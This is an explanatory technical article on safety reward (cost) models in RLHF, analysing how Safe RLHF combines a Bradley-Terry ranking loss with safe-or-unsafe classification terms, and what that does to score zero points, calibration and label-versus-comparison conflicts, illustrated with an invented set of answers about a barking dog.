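# Combining ranking losses with safe-or-unsafe classification in reward models

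## What comparisons and safety labels each tell a model

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number, which developers use to train a language model. Most reward models learn from comparisons, in which human raters read two responses to the same prompt and pick one. A few also learn from safety labels, in which a rater reads one response and calls it safe or unsafe. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known model trained on both, called a cost model. A higher score means a more harmful response, and a score above zero should mean an unsafe one.

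A reward model's score, when trained with both losses, may correspond to a probability that a response is acceptable, or it may still only rank responses, with zero as the cutoff between safe and unsafe. Telling which starts with the data, because comparisons and safety labels carry different information.

### From raters to a policy

Cost models belong to a family of methods called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. Next, they collect preferences from raters and fit a reward model to them. Finally, the language model, now called the policy, writes responses to many prompts. The developers score each response with the reward model and adjust the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely, or less likely if the score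 measures harm.

Raters could also grade each response on its own, say from 1 to 5, but common practice is to train on rankings and keep ratings as side information. Lambert points out that the chosen answer in a ranking is only better than the alternatives shown. Raters will pick one even if every answer is right or every answer is wrong. This is a safety problem when they rank by harm, because the answer they choose as least harmful may still be dangerous.

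### The Bradley-Terry model and its missing zero

To turn comparisons into scores, nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that estimates the strength of competitors from the results of paired contests. Write r(a) for the score of response a. The model then sets

P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

When two responses have equal scores, each has a predicted probability of 0.5 of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's probability to 0.73, and a lead of 3 raises it to 0.95. Training adjusts the network to make the observed choices as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is −log of the predicted probability of the actual winner. In Dai and colleagues' harm data, the "winner" is the response that the rater found more harmful.

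*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives assumptions under which the Bradley-Terry formula holds. It assumes that each response has a fixed true score, and that each rater adds a personal bias to each response's score and picks the response with the higher total. It also assumes that the difference between a rater's two biases follows a logistic distribution. P(a beats b) is then the share of raters who would choose a.

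An invented example makes the formula concrete. A user asks how to stop a neighbour's dog from barking all night, and a language model writes four answers:

- A suggests talking to the neighbour and, if that fails, calling the council.
- B suggests an ultrasonic device that makes an unpleasant sound whenever the dog barks.
- C suggests opening the gate at night so that the dog runs away.
- D suggests poisoning the dog.

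Raters who rank these four responses by harm put D first, then C, then B, then A, which gives six pairs. Suppose a model trained on such rankings gives the scores in the second column below. For the pair D and C, the probability of the observed choice is σ(5.0 − 3.5) = σ(1.5) = 0.82, and the loss is −ln 0.82 = 0.20. The same calculation gives the losses for the other five pairs. The remaining columns show the same scores after subtracting a constant from all four.

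| Response | Scores as trained | 2.75 lower | 6 lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (talk to the neighbour) | 1.0 | −1.75 | −5.0 |
| B (ultrasonic device) | 2.0 | −0.75 | −4.0 |
| C (open the gate) | 3.5 | 0.75 | −2.5 |
| D (poison) | 5.0 | 2.25 | −1.0 |
| Average loss over six pairs | 0.144 | 0.144 | 0.144 |
| Responses above zero | all four | C and D | none |

The loss is the same for all three columns because each term contains only a difference between scores, so the constant cancels. This means that no number of comparisons can determine which column is right. The choice matters if zero is the threshold for an acceptable response, because the advice to talk to the neighbour would then be classified as unacceptable under the first column, and the poison response as acceptable under the last.

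The constant can also differ between prompts. Raters compare responses to one prompt at a time, so a model could add 3 to every score on one prompt and subtract 3 from every score on the next without changing the loss. Sun and colleagues see no inherent advantage in keeping comparisons within a prompt, and comparing responses across prompts would tie these constants to one another, but one shared constant would remain free. A trained network's scores do have some absolute level, but the comparisons don't determine it.

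Comparisons don't fix a zero point for the score, but this hardly matters for ordinary RLHF. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, since any transformation that preserves the order also preserves which response is best. The zero point matters when a limit is set on the score. Dai and colleagues train the policy to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average cost under a threshold, and adding a constant to every cost would change which policies meet that threshold.

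### How the raters worked

Dai and colleagues took their two-stage annotation procedure from a sister project at Peking University. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure in detail.

To assign a safety label, a rater reads a prompt together with one response and checks the pair against 14 categories of harm, including hate speech, privacy violation, self-harm and animal abuse. The pair is labeled "safe" only if it poses no risk in any category. The rater judges the prompt and response as a whole, so a dangerous prompt with a harmless response counts as safe.

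In the second stage, a rater sees several responses to the same prompt, each already labeled safe or unsafe, and ranks them once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness. Ji and colleagues separate the two rankings because they can conflict. In their example, a detailed and accurate answer to a request for the synthesis of methamphetamine is both helpful and extremely harmful. If a rater thinks a label is wrong, they can flag the response, and the research team re-examines every comparison that involves it. The harmlessness ranking must always place safe responses above unsafe ones.

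In Dai and colleagues' version, each prompt has 3 to 6 responses. A set of k responses yields k(k−1)/2 pairs, so each prompt contributes 3 to 15 pairs. Each record in the harm data holds the prompt, two responses, the rater's choice of the more harmful one, and a safety label for each response. Raters label each response independently, so a pair can contain two safe responses, two unsafe ones, or one of each. The 70 raters, chosen from about 200 candidates, had each reached 90% accuracy against the researchers' answer key. The researchers then sampled at least 10% of every batch and accepted the batch only at 90% agreement.

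Dai and colleagues report that raters agreed with each other 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on "safety", but only 61.65% when they gave a single preference that combined the two. They count this as an argument for asking separately. The researchers' approval rate for the annotations also fell below 80% with the combined question. The gain in agreement is modest, given that two people guessing between two options would agree half the time.

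The paper also does not specify whether the 66.53% for "safety" measures agreement on the labels or on the harmlessness rankings. The BeaverTails figures suggest the rankings, since Ji and colleagues found 81.68% agreement on safety labels but only 60.91% on harmlessness comparisons and 62.39% on helpfulness. If that pattern carries over, raters agree much more readily on whether a response is unsafe than on which of two responses is worse. This makes sense because many pairs contain two refusals, or two equally bad sets of instructions, and the rater still has to order them.

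*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), the later version of the procedure, replaced the 14 categories with 19 and added three levels of severity (minor, moderate and severe). Its handbook states that even two responses at the same level of harm differ in safety, and explicitly requires raters to order them unless the content is nearly identical. In one published example, a user asks how to break into a government database. Both responses describe phishing attacks and are labelled "unsafe" and "severe", but the rater still marked one as less harmful.

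This version also uses GPT-4 to propose labels with an analysis, which the raters then accept or amend. Agreement among GPT-4, crowdworkers, quality inspectors, the project manager and researchers ranges from 82.3% to 88.2%. These numbers aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. Raters who have read a suggested answer are no longer independent of it or of each other, so part of the agreement may come from the suggestion.

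### One prompt, two kinds of record

The barking dog example shows how comparisons and safety labels provide different information. Suppose the raters label A and B safe, and C and D unsafe.

The ranking alone, D above C above B above A, is compatible with five sets of labels, because the line between safe and unsafe could lie above D, below A, or in any of the three gaps. The labels alone rule out four of those five sets, but they don't determine the order within each group. Under the BeaverTails rule, every unsafe response ranks as more harmful than every safe one, so the labels leave 4 of the 24 possible orders. Together, the ranking and the labels leave one order and one position for the line.

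Four of the six comparisons are redundant here, because each pairs a safe answer with an unsafe one and the labels already determine the result. Only the comparisons of D with C and B with A add information. These two still matter because a policy that currently produces only answers like C and D needs a signal for which is better. Dai and colleagues say that the comparisons are meant to give optimisation its direction.

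The ranking does not show whether D is slightly or vastly worse than C, and the label on B does not show whether the ultrasonic device was an easy case or a close call. A model can learn these distances only from disagreement, either among raters who judge the same response or across many similar responses that received different verdicts. If 95% of raters find D worse than C, the Bradley-Terry model puts the two scores 3 apart; if 73% do, it puts them 1 apart. Similarly, a response's score ends up far from zero if nearly all raters would give it the same label, and close to zero if they are split.

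### Three measures that can come apart

A model trained on both records invites three different tests.

**Ranking accuracy** is the share of held-out pairs that the model orders as the raters did. **Classification accuracy** is the share of single responses that the model scores with the correct sign, which is positive for responses labeled unsafe and negative for those labeled safe. The BeaverTails paper reports both, calling them "preference accuracy" and "sign accuracy".

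**Calibration** is agreement between predicted probability and observed frequency. It requires a probability, which usually comes from reading the score as log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), and applying the sigmoid function to recover p. For example, a score of 0.85 becomes σ(0.85) = 0.70. Roitman (2026) describes the standard test in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, a self-published practitioner's guide. Of all the cases to which the model gave 70%, about 70% should turn out positive, and the same must hold at every other level.

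A model can pass any one of these tests and fail the other two. The table below lists three invented models' scores for the four answers about the dog. Four cases are too few to estimate a frequency, so suppose the same scores and labels recur over a thousand similar prompts.

| Response | Safety label | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | safe | −5.0 | −0.1 | 0 |
| B | safe | −4.0 | −0.2 | 0 |
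| C | unsafe | −2.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| D | unsafe | −1.0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Ranking accuracy | | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | orders no pair |
| Classification accuracy | | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4, if zero counts as safe |
| Calibrated? | | no | no | yes |

Model X orders every pair correctly but classifies every answer as safe. It gives the poison answer, D, a 27% chance of being unsafe, although raters always label such answers unsafe.

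Model Y gets every sign right but orders both same-label pairs incorrectly. The 4 pairs out of 6 that it orders correctly are the mixed-label ones, which any model with perfect signs gets right. Its probabilities are far too close to 50%, with 55% for C and 52% for D when the observed frequency is 100%.

Model Z gives every response a score of zero, which means a 50% probability of being unsafe. Exactly half of the responses are unsafe, so the model is perfectly calibrated, but it is useless for telling safe responses from unsafe ones. In the larger BeaverTails release, raters labelled 55.36% of the question-answer pairs unsafe. A model that gave every pair a score of 0.215, which corresponds to that rate, would be calibrated on that dataset while ignoring the text. Both models lack what Roitman calls *sharpness*, the ability to give different cases different probabilities.

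A model that passes the ranking and classification tests but fails the calibration test is more worrying in practice. Multiplying the scores in the middle column of the earlier table (−1.75, −0.75, 0.75 and 2.25) by ten changes neither their signs nor their order, so ranking accuracy and classification accuracy stay the same. But the probability that C is unsafe rises from 68% to 99.9%. Papers that report only the two accuracies, however high, therefore don't show whether the model is calibrated.

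### Calibrated to what?

A calibrated safety score can track the share of raters who would label a response unsafe under given guidelines. Weather forecasts can be checked against whether it rains, but there is no similar event that shows whether a response is unsafe. The dataset records only whether particular people, working from a particular handbook, called it safe or unsafe.

Suppose 3 in 10 raters would call the ultrasonic device unsafe because it distresses the animal. Its score should then be ln(0.3/0.7), or −0.85. If 9 in 10 would call opening the gate unsafe, C's score should be ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.2. A cost model that scored each response this way, using the share of raters who would call it unsafe, would be both calibrated and sharp.

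The larger BeaverTails release provides some data on these shares. Each question-answer pair was labeled by 3.34 different crowdworkers on average, so one can count how many said "unsafe". The count is coarse, since three raters can only produce shares of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The overall agreement rate gives a rough idea of how much lies between the extremes. If 81.68% is the chance that two raters give the same response the same label, then they differ about 18% of the time. That would happen if every response split its raters roughly 90 to 10, or if 37% of responses split them evenly and the rest got unanimous labels. The difference matters for placing a boundary between safe and unsafe, but one can't tell from the average which case is true.

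The share of responses labeled unsafe also depends on the labeling guidelines. The PKU-SafeRLHF guidelines, for instance, give a plain list of swear words, written for a user who asked for one, as an example of an unsafe response. Another company's guidelines might well allow it. The 14 categories of BeaverTails include controversial topics and politics, while the later list of 19 drops that category and adds one for copyright infringement. The same response can therefore need a different score after the guidelines are revised.

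The zero point of a safety score also depends on who the raters are. BeaverTails acknowledges that its crowdworkers had similar cultural backgrounds, and Safe RLHF used only raters who had matched the researchers' answer key 90% of the time. Such screening removes some of the disagreement that a wider public would show, which pushes the share of raters who call a response unsafe towards 0 or 1. A calibrated score of exactly zero would mean that raters from this pool, following their handbook, would split evenly on whether the response is safe.

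## The combined loss, term by term

Comparisons leave a constant in the scores undetermined, and safety labels can fix it. Dai and colleagues use both, by adding two classification terms to the Bradley-Terry ranking term. Take two responses to the same prompt. Write c_w for the cost of the response that the rater found more harmful, and c_l for the cost of the other. The loss for the pair is

−log σ(c_w − c_l) − log σ(s_w · c_w) − log σ(s_l · c_l)

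where s_w and s_l are the safety labels, written as +1 for unsafe and −1 for safe. Training minimises the average of this sum over all pairs. It is equation 6 in the preprint of Safe RLHF and equation 4 in the version published at the ICLR conference in 2024. The subscripts stand for "win" and "lose", and the winner is again the more harmful response, not the better one as in most RLHF papers.

Multiplying c by s makes the loss depend on the probability the model assigns to the correct label. That probability is σ(c) for unsafe and σ(−c), which equals 1 − σ(c), for safe. A response labelled unsafe therefore contributes −log σ(c), and one labelled safe contributes −log σ(−c). This is the loss used in logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome.

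The four answers about the barking dog show what the extra terms do. As before, raters label talking to the neighbour (A) and the ultrasonic device (B) safe, and opening the gate (C) and poison (D) unsafe. The columns are the three sets of scores that the comparisons alone could not distinguish.

| | Scores as trained | 2.75 lower | 6 lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs of A, B, C, D | 1.0, 2.0, 3.5, 5.0 | −1.75, −0.75, 0.75, 2.25 | −5.0, −4.0, −2.5, −1.0 |
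| Ranking term, average per pair | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Classification terms, average per pair | 1.74 | 0.52 | 1.96 |
| Total | 1.88 | 0.66 | 2.10 |

The ranking term is the same in every column, so differences in the combined loss come only from the classification terms. These are by far the lowest in the middle column, where every score has the correct sign.

### The virtual response

Dai and colleagues point out that the whole combined loss fits the Bradley-Terry model, including the classification terms. They imagine a virtual response, y_0, which lies on the boundary between safe and unsafe and has a cost of zero. Nobody has to write y_0, because the formula uses only its cost. Under Bradley-Terry, the probability that a response with cost c is more harmful than y_0 is σ(c − 0) = σ(c). An "unsafe" label therefore counts as a judgment that the response is more harmful than y_0, and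 a "safe" label as a judgment that it is less harmful.

On this reading, y_0 is a fifth answer alongside the four about the dog, with its score fixed at zero. Each term of the loss corresponds to a comparison between two of the five, and the whole loss is the negative log-likelihood of all the results. Comparisons among the four answers alone would leave the loss unchanged if the same constant were added to all their scores, and this constant could differ from prompt to prompt. The safe-or-unsafe labels determine the constant for each prompt because they compare answers with y_0, which scores zero for every prompt.

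The reading implicitly assumes that labels and comparisons share one noise scale. A cost of 1 means both that 73% of raters would call the response unsafe and that 73% would pick it as more harmful than a response whose cost is zero. Raters could well be more consistent in one of these judgments than in the other. A more general model would divide the difference between two costs by a separate constant T before applying σ, and would learn T from the data. Equation 6 in effect sets T to 1.

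### How each term moves the scores

Training moves each score against the gradient of the loss. The derivative of −log σ(z) is −σ(−z), which gives these pushes, where a positive number raises the cost:

push on c_w = σ(c_l − c_w) + s_w · σ(−s_w · c_w)

push on c_l = −σ(c_l − c_w) + s_l · σ(−s_l · c_l)

Every σ in these formulas is the probability that the model gave to the outcome that did not occur. If a rater judged one response more harmful and the model gave the opposite judgment an 18% chance, the ranking term raises the cost of the more harmful response with a strength of 0.18 and lowers the cost of the other with the same strength. If the model gave a 32% chance of "safe" to a response labelled unsafe, the classification term raises its cost with a strength of 0.32. Each strength is at most 1 and shrinks as the prediction approaches the data.

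The table shows this calculation for one pair of each kind. The costs for the mixed and both-unsafe pairs come from the middle column above, and the both-safe pair has costs of −0.5 and −1.0.

| Pair | Response | Cost | Ranking push | Label push | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unsafe, one safe | C (open the gate) | 0.75 | +0.18 | +0.32 | +0.50 |
| | B (ultrasonic device) | −0.75 | −0.18 | −0.32 | −0.50 |
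| Both safe | B (ultrasonic device) | −0.5 | +0.38 | −0.38 | 0 |
| | A (talk to the neighbour) | −1.0 | −0.38 | −0.27 | −0.65 |
| Both unsafe | D (poison) | 2.25 | +0.18 | +0.10 | +0.28 |
| | C (open the gate) | 0.75 | −0.18 | +0.32 | +0.14 |

In the mixed pair, both terms raise the cost of opening the gate and lower the cost of the ultrasonic device. The labels roughly triple the strength of this push without changing its direction.

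Pairs with matching labels are more common than mixed pairs. In the first round of Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues had 12,811 pairs with two safe responses, 13,687 with two unsafe responses and 4,837 with one of each, so about 85% had matching labels.

In the both-safe pair, the rater found the ultrasonic device more harmful than talking to the neighbour, so the ranking term raises the device's cost with a strength of σ(−1.0 + 0.5) = σ(−0.5) = 0.378. The rater also labelled the device safe, so the classification term lowers its cost with a strength of σ(−0.5), also 0.378. The two terms cancel, leaving the device's cost unchanged. Both terms lower the cost of talking to the neighbour, with strengths of 0.378 from ranking and 0.269 from classification, for a total of about 0.65.

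### Half the cost

The exact cancellation is an instance of a general rule. Hold the safer response fixed at c_l and ask where the more harmful one comes to rest. Its two pushes balance when

σ(c_l − c_w) = σ(c_w)

Because σ is strictly increasing, equal outputs require equal inputs, so c_l − c_w = c_w, which gives c_w = c_l / 2. The more harmful of two safe responses settles at half the cost of the safer one. Below that value, the ranking push is stronger and raises the cost, and above it, the label push is stronger and lowers the cost. Half of a negative number is negative, so the more harmful response's cost has the correct sign as long as the safer one's does.

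For two unsafe responses the rule is mirrored, so the less harmful one settles at half the cost of the more harmful one, and both costs stay above zero. With the cost of poison at 2.25, the cost of opening the gate would settle at 1.125. It starts at 0.75 in the table, so its total push is upward.

The sign of the score still matches the safety label, but its size no longer depends on the label alone. If talking to the neighbour has a cost of −4 and the ultrasonic device has a cost of −2, the device's cost corresponds to a 12% chance of being unsafe. If the costs are −1 and −0.5 instead, the chance is 38%. The device has the same safety label in both cases, but the ranking term keeps its cost higher than the label alone would, at a level that depends on the other response in the pair.

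Both terms keep pushing the safer response's cost down, so it doesn't stay fixed. If this pair were the only data, that cost would fall forever, the other would follow at half the distance from zero, and the loss would approach zero. This doesn't happen in practice because raters contradict each other on similar responses, and because all costs depend on the same network weights, so changing one changes many others.

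Dai and colleagues also add a penalty on the average squared cost, to stabilise training and help the model generalise. It pulls every cost towards zero, regardless of the raters' comparisons and labels. They set its strength to zero in the first of their three rounds and to 0.01 in the other two. At 0.01, training on the both-safe pair alone would settle at costs of about −2.5 and −5.4.

### How often each label counts

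Equation 6 has no coefficient for adjusting the balance between ranking and classification, so the balance follows from computing the loss over pairs of responses. Each pair contributes one ranking term and two classification terms, one for each response. A prompt with k responses therefore contributes k(k−1)/2 ranking terms and k(k−1) classification terms. The ratio is 1:2 for every k because the loss counts each response's label once for every pair that includes it.

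| Responses to the prompt | Ranking terms | Classification terms | Times each label counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 12 | 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 20 | 4 |
| 6 | 15 | 30 | 5 |

Raters could also mark a pair as invalid. Dropping such a pair removes one ranking term and two classification terms, so the two-to-one ratio still holds. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) object in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that k(k−1)/2 comparisons outweigh k labels, but that count describes a loss in which each label appears once.

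For a single response, the 1:2 ratio means that every ranking push comes with one label push of equal weight. This equal weighting keeps the more harmful of two safe responses below zero. Suppose the label push had a weight of v instead of 1. When the more harmful response has a cost of exactly zero, the ranking push upward is σ(c_l), where c_l is the safer response's cost, and the label push downward is v/2. If c_l is just below zero, σ(c_l) is just below 1/2, so any v below 1 would let the more harmful response rise above zero in some cases. Equation 6 therefore gives labels the smallest weight that prevents this for every pair of safe responses.

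An earlier version of the loss, in the BeaverTails paper, did not have this property. Ji and colleagues averaged the classification term over single responses instead of pairs, which halves its weight relative to equation 6. With the safer response at −1.0, the other would then settle at about +0.06, on the unsafe side of zero, even though it is labeled safe. This difference in averaging is easy to miss when reimplementing the method.

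The Bradley-Terry interpretation is right about the form of the loss, but it overstates how much independent evidence the data contain, because it treats each repeated label as the result of an independent contest. In a set of six responses, one rater's verdict on a response counts five times, as if the response had met y_0 five times with the same result each time. In a set of three, the same verdict counts twice. A prompt with six responses also contributes 15 pairs, five times as many as a prompt with three.

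### One noise scale for two judgments

The half-cost rule assumed that every rater gives the same verdict. When raters disagree, the average label push is the observed share of unsafe verdicts minus the predicted share. If 90% of raters call opening the gate unsafe, the average push on its cost is 0.90 − σ(c). Labels alone would settle the cost where σ(c) = 0.90, the calibrated value, but the comparisons may move it.

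In the earlier example, the shares were 90% for opening the gate and 30% for the ultrasonic device, which give calibrated costs of 2.20 and −0.85. The gap of about 3.04 implies that raters should rank opening the gate as the more harmful answer 95% of the time.

For mixed pairs, this prediction is exact. Under the BeaverTails ranking rule, the comparison only repeats the labels. If the two labels are independent, raters call opening the gate unsafe and the device safe in 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% of cases, and the reverse in 0.1 × 0.3 = 3%. Opening the gate therefore ranks as worse in 63 of every 66 cases where the labels differ, or 95%. For any two shares p and q, the same calculation gives σ of the difference between their log-odds, which is the Bradley-Terry formula with T = 1.

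In the remaining 34% of cases the two labels match, and the rater has to make a fresh judgment about which answer is worse. Nothing guarantees that this judgment has the same noise scale. If raters pick opening the gate only 65% of the time in these cases, they pick it about 85% of the time overall. No two costs can reproduce shares of 90%, 30% and 85% at once, so minimising the loss produces a compromise:

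| | Share of raters | Model's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the gate is unsafe | 90% | 84% |
| The ultrasonic device is unsafe | 30% | 36% |
| Opening the gate is the more harmful | 85% | 91% |

Both signs and the order are correct, but all three probabilities are off by about six percentage points. Neither more data nor a larger network would help, because the error comes from the form of the loss. If raters were more decisive about matching pairs than the labels imply, the error would reverse, pushing the two probabilities towards 0 and 1. In this example, learning the separate constant T, with a value of about 1.75, would remove the error completely.

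It is hard to say how large the effect is on real data. Ji and colleagues found much lower agreement on harmlessness comparisons than on safety labels. Comparisons could be noisier than labels, or both could have the same noise scale, with most responses far from the boundary and close to one another. Separating the two explanations would require many labels and many comparisons for the same responses.

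### The same anchor in search ranking

The virtual response has a precedent outside language models. A search engine that shows advertisements has to rank them and also estimate the probability that a user will click on each one, because the price of a click depends on that probability. *Scale Calibration of Deep Ranking Models* (Yan, Qin and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Google, explains why popular ranking losses aren't enough for this. Here too, adding the same constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so the scores can't serve as click probabilities. The average score can also drift without limit during long training.

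One of their solutions adds a virtual candidate to each list, with a score fixed at zero. They show that for a pairwise loss of the Bradley-Terry form, this is the same as adding a logistic regression term for each real candidate. The result has the same structure as equation 6, except that each label counts once per candidate. The paper came out more than a year before Safe RLHF. Dai and colleagues don't cite it and may well have arrived at the idea independently.

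The two settings differ in where the comparisons come from. In search ranking with clicks as labels, the training program derives comparisons from the labels. A clicked result beats an ignored one, and two ignored results produce no comparison, so every pair is a mixed pair. The terms therefore never conflict, and for independent clicks the shared noise scale holds exactly, by the calculation above. Neither property carries over to the work of Dai and colleagues, because most of their comparisons are between responses with the same label.

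Yan and colleagues also measured calibration. Their main experiments used a different ranking loss, softmax, which scores a whole list at once. The table gives their results on Web30K, a public collection of about 31,500 search queries, with each document labelled relevant or not. Ranking quality runs from 0 to 1. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed frequency across ten groups of documents.

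| Training loss | Ranking quality | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.457 | 0.114 |
| Ranking only | 0.500 | 0.543 |
| Ranking with a virtual candidate | 0.501 | 0.160 |

The virtual candidate removed most of the calibration error without any loss in ranking, though labels alone still gave the best-calibrated scores. A follow-up involving some of the same researchers, *Regression Compatible Listwise Objectives for Calibrated Ranking with Binary Relevance* (Qin, Kar and colleagues, 2023), argues against simply adding ranking and regression objectives together, because the two are not necessarily compatible, which makes the trade-off worse for both. *Unconstrained Monotonic Calibration of Predictions in Deep Ranking Systems* (2025) lists several later attempts to reconcile the two objectives. One gives the model separate outputs for "click" and "no click", so that ranking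 and calibration no longer depend on a single number.

Researchers began combining the two losses in safety reward models in 2023. That July, Meta described an auxiliary safety loss for Llama 2, its family of language models. Added to the safety reward model's ranking loss, it helped the model catch more unsafe responses. Higher scores meant safer responses, the opposite of Safe RLHF's convention, but zero again separated safe from unsafe. The BeaverTails version appeared the same month, and equation 6 followed in October.

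*Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) still uses equation 6 unchanged, for the model that scores harmlessness in its evaluations. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) similarly combines a classification objective with training to rank responses by the severity of a violation. Its model was the most accurate of those compared at picking the safer of two responses. Experiments that removed parts of the training showed that this accuracy came mainly from the data added to teach severity, but classification accuracy did not.

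## When the two terms agree and when they conflict

If the same scores minimise two losses, they also minimise any weighted sum of the two, so combining the losses does no harm. If the minima differ, training reaches a compromise that depends on the weights. The ranking and classification terms of equation 6 can agree or conflict, depending on how the raters' comparisons relate to their labels.

### The condition for agreement

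Take two responses to one prompt. Let p₁ be the share of raters who would label response 1 unsafe, p₂ the share who would label response 2 unsafe, and q the share who would call response 2 the more harmful. With enough data, the classification terms alone bring each cost to the log-odds of its share, so that σ(c₁) = p₁ and σ(c₂) = p₂. The ranking term alone brings the costs to a distance where σ(c₂ − c₁) = q. Both can hold at once only if

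q = σ(log-odds of p₂ − log-odds of p₁)

Mixed pairs meet this condition if the two labels are independent. The calculation for the open gate and the ultrasonic device used shares of 90% and 30%, but it works for any two shares.

Response 2 is the only unsafe one with probability p₂(1 − p₁), and response 1 is the only unsafe one with probability p₁(1 − p₂). Among pairs with exactly one unsafe response, response 2 therefore counts as more harmful with probability

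p₂(1 − p₁) / [p₂(1 − p₁) + p₁(1 − p₂)]

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by p₂(1 − p₁) gives 1/(1 + R), where R is the odds p₁/(1 − p₁) divided by the odds p₂/(1 − p₂). Since ln R is the log-odds of p₁ minus the log-odds of p₂, the fraction equals the right-hand side of the condition.

Bipartite ranking is the problem of ordering items with yes-or-no labels so that the "yes" items come first. A function that scores pairs of items can't generally be written as one item's score minus the other's. Menon and Williamson (2014) prove in *Bipartite Ranking* that with the logistic loss the best such function can be, and that the single-item scores are the log-odds plus an arbitrary constant. They call this lemma a peculiar re-expression of Bayes' rule. Given this result, the labels only have to set the constant, and the two terms of a combined loss never conflict.

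### Sharper and blunter comparisons

The lemma covers only mixed pairs. Most pairs in the first round of Safe RLHF had matching labels, and raters ordered those too.

In the barking dog example, the ultrasonic device sounds only when the dog barks, and 30% of raters would call that advice unsafe. Suppose the language model also writes a version in which the device runs all night, and 45% would call that version unsafe. If the labels are independent, only the all-night version is labeled unsafe in 0.45 × 0.70 = 31.5% of cases, and only the bark-triggered version in 0.30 × 0.55 = 16.5%. The two terms therefore agree only if q = 31.5/(31.5 + 16.5), or about 66%.

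The labels match in the remaining 52% of cases. If raters picked the all-night device in 66% of those cases, q would be 66% overall and the terms would agree. If they chose at random, q would be about 58%, a weaker preference than the labels imply. If they always picked the all-night device, q would be 83.5%, a stronger preference than the labels imply.

Comparisons can be even more one-sided if each rater's two labels aren't independent. Strict raters may call both devices unsafe and lenient raters may call both safe, but nearly all of them could still think that running the device all night is worse. Suppose 28% call both unsafe, 53% call neither unsafe, 17% object only to the all-night device and 2% only to the other one. The shares calling each device unsafe are still 45% and 30%. The two labels match for 81% of raters, and if 78 of every 81 of them pick the all-night device as worse,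 q is 17% + 78% = 95%.

A rater's strictness shifts the safety labels of both responses in the same direction but cancels out when the rater compares them. In Sun and colleagues' account of Bradley-Terry, any bias a rater applies equally to both responses disappears from the difference. It is unclear how much Dai and colleagues' raters vary in strictness, though the screening test probably narrowed the range.

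### A mostly safe response with a positive cost

Now take p₁ = 0.30, p₂ = 0.45 and q = 0.95, and minimise equation 6. Its average push on each cost has to be zero, which gives

σ(c₁) = p₁ − g

σ(c₂) = p₂ + g

where g = q − σ(c₂ − c₁) is the amount by which the model underestimates how often raters pick response 2. Solving these numerically gives g = 0.108, and costs of about −1.44 and +0.23. The all-night device lands on the unsafe side of zero, although 55% of raters call it safe.

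The table shows where the costs settle for other values of q, with the labels unchanged.

| Raters who find response 2 more harmful | Cost 1 | Cost 2 | Predicted chance 1 is unsafe | Predicted chance 2 is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.61 | −0.41 | 35% | 40% |
| 66% (agreement) | −0.85 | −0.20 | 30% | 45% |
| 80% | −1.10 | 0 | 25% | 50% |
| 95% | −1.44 | +0.23 | 19% | 56% |
| 100% | −1.58 | +0.32 | 17% | 58% |

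The ranking doesn't get its way either. At q = 95% the fitted costs imply that only 84% of raters would pick response 2.

The 80% in the middle row is an exact threshold. When c₂ is zero, σ(c₂) is 1/2, so g must be 1/2 − p₂ and σ(c₁) must be p₁ + p₂ − 1/2. Substituting these into the definition of g gives the general threshold, q = 2 − p₁ − 2p₂. Any larger q pushes c₂ above zero.

Because q can't exceed 1, the sign can flip only if p₁ + 2p₂ is greater than 1. If more raters call response 2 unsafe than response 1, this requires p₂ to be above one third. In a set of six responses, the bound falls to 27%, because comparisons with the other five can all raise one response's score. Sharp comparisons can therefore make the model misclassify a response that divides the raters, but not one that nearly all of them accept.

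The opposite error matters more for safety. If 55% of raters call response 1 unsafe, 70% call response 2 unsafe and 95% rank response 2 as worse, the same calculation gives costs of −0.23 and +1.44. Response 1 is then scored as safe even though most raters call it unsafe.

Giving comparisons their own noise scale, a constant T, would resolve the conflict in any one of these pairs. T would have to be about 0.22 for the two ultrasonic devices, but it was 1.75 in the earlier open-gate example, where the comparisons were less decisive than the labels implied. A single T for the whole dataset can't fit both pairs, so learning T would help only to the extent that the mismatch is similar across prompts.

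### Why the average prediction stays put

In every row of the table, the two predicted probabilities add up to 75%, as do the raters' shares of 30% and 45%. This is because adding the equations above cancels g and leaves σ(c₁) + σ(c₂) = p₁ + p₂. The same was true of the open gate, where the predictions of 84% and 36% and the shares of 90% and 30% both added up to 120%.

The reason goes beyond pairs. Adding a constant to every cost leaves the ranking term unchanged, so the ranking term exerts no net push on such a common shift. Only the classification terms do, and at the minimum their pushes must cancel:

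sum of predicted probabilities = sum of observed shares

The ranking term can therefore spread the individual predictions apart, or pull them together when the comparisons only weakly distinguish between responses, but it can't change their average.

If training could adjust every cost independently, this rule would hold within each prompt, because adding the same constant to all of one prompt's costs also leaves the ranking term unchanged. A real network can't adjust every cost independently, but if its last layer has a trainable bias, the rule holds over the training data as a whole, with each label weighted as in equation 6.

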